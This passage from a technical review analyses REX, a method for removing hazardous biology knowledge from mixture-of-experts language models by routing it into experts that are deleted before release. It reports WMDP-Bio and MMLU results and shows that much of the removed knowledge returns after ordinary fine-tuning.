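All the methods that route learning during pretraining require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues try to get a similar result with a model that has already been trained. Their method, REX, is meant to move hazardous knowledge in a mixture-of-experts model into new experts that a developer can delete before releasing the model.

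They start by finding the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. If $f_i$ is how often the router chooses expert $i$, the score is

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the highest scores and weaken the originals by a fixed factor. Ranking by $f_i^{\text{hazardous}}$ alone would tend to select experts that are highly active on all text, which is the same problem LAP had with neurons.

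They then continue training so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text, which skips the new experts in the forward pass, updates only the original ones. Both kinds of text update the router, and additional loss terms train it to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. Finally, they delete the new experts.

This removed only part of the knowledge. Each cell below gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, followed by accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Random guessing would score 25% on either.

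| Model | Original | New experts deleted | RMU alone | Deletion, then RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 / 82.4 | 62.9 / 78.6 | 41.6 / 81.8 | 32.4 / 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 / 85.0 | 64.3 / 82.3 | 33.3 / 84.5 | 29.6 / 81.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9 / 74.3 | 70.2 / 72.1 | 48.5 / 72.2 | 33.6 / 68.7 |

Deletion alone removed between 16% and 35% of the accuracy above chance. The choice of experts mattered, since deleting the same number of random original experts from Intern-S2 lowered accuracy only from 79.4% to 78.9%. But much of the knowledge remained in the original experts, and some was probably in the attention layers and other parts that this training didn't update. Jin and colleagues therefore apply RMU to the remaining model as a cleanup step.

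Jin and colleagues report in their abstract that deleting the new experts lowers Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points. That figure compares the model with and without the new experts after the cleanup has changed everything around them. Putting the experts back raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the experts store the knowledge. The experts may instead let hazardous text bypass the parts that RMU disrupted, since they receive about two-thirds to three-quarters of the routing weight on such text.

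With the cleanup, general ability also fell, by 4 to 6 points on MMLU. Ten biology and health subjects close to the target make up 15% of the questions but account for 57% to 75% of the decrease. Intern-S2's accuracy on those ten subjects was 68.2% with the cleanup, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.4 points, but Gemma's score on GSM8K, the test of maths problems, dropped from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

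Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio before and after. For the last column, they left the new experts in place during fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards.

| Model | RMU alone | REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | REX, experts deleted after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
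| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.6 → 78.8 | 32.4 → 63.0 | 32.4 → 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 33.3 → 81.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 29.6 → 55.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 48.5 → 71.5 | 33.6 → 55.7 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

After RMU alone, fine-tuning on data unrelated to biology restored most of the lost accuracy. REX did much better when the new experts stayed in place during fine-tuning, apparently because they absorbed changes that would otherwise have restored the knowledge elsewhere. The abstract reports these results, which apply when a developer finishes all the fine-tuning before deleting the experts.

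The public model doesn't include the new experts, so the middle column is closer to what would happen if someone downloaded and fine-tuned it. In that column, accuracy in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to the levels that deletion alone had left, 62.9% and 64.3%. The simplest explanation is that deletion removed about a third of the measured knowledge, while the cleanup only suppressed the rest. In Gemma, accuracy stayed well below the 70.2% that deletion alone had left, so more of the cleanup's effect remained. This recovery was accidental, and deliberate fine-tuning on biology would presumably restore more.
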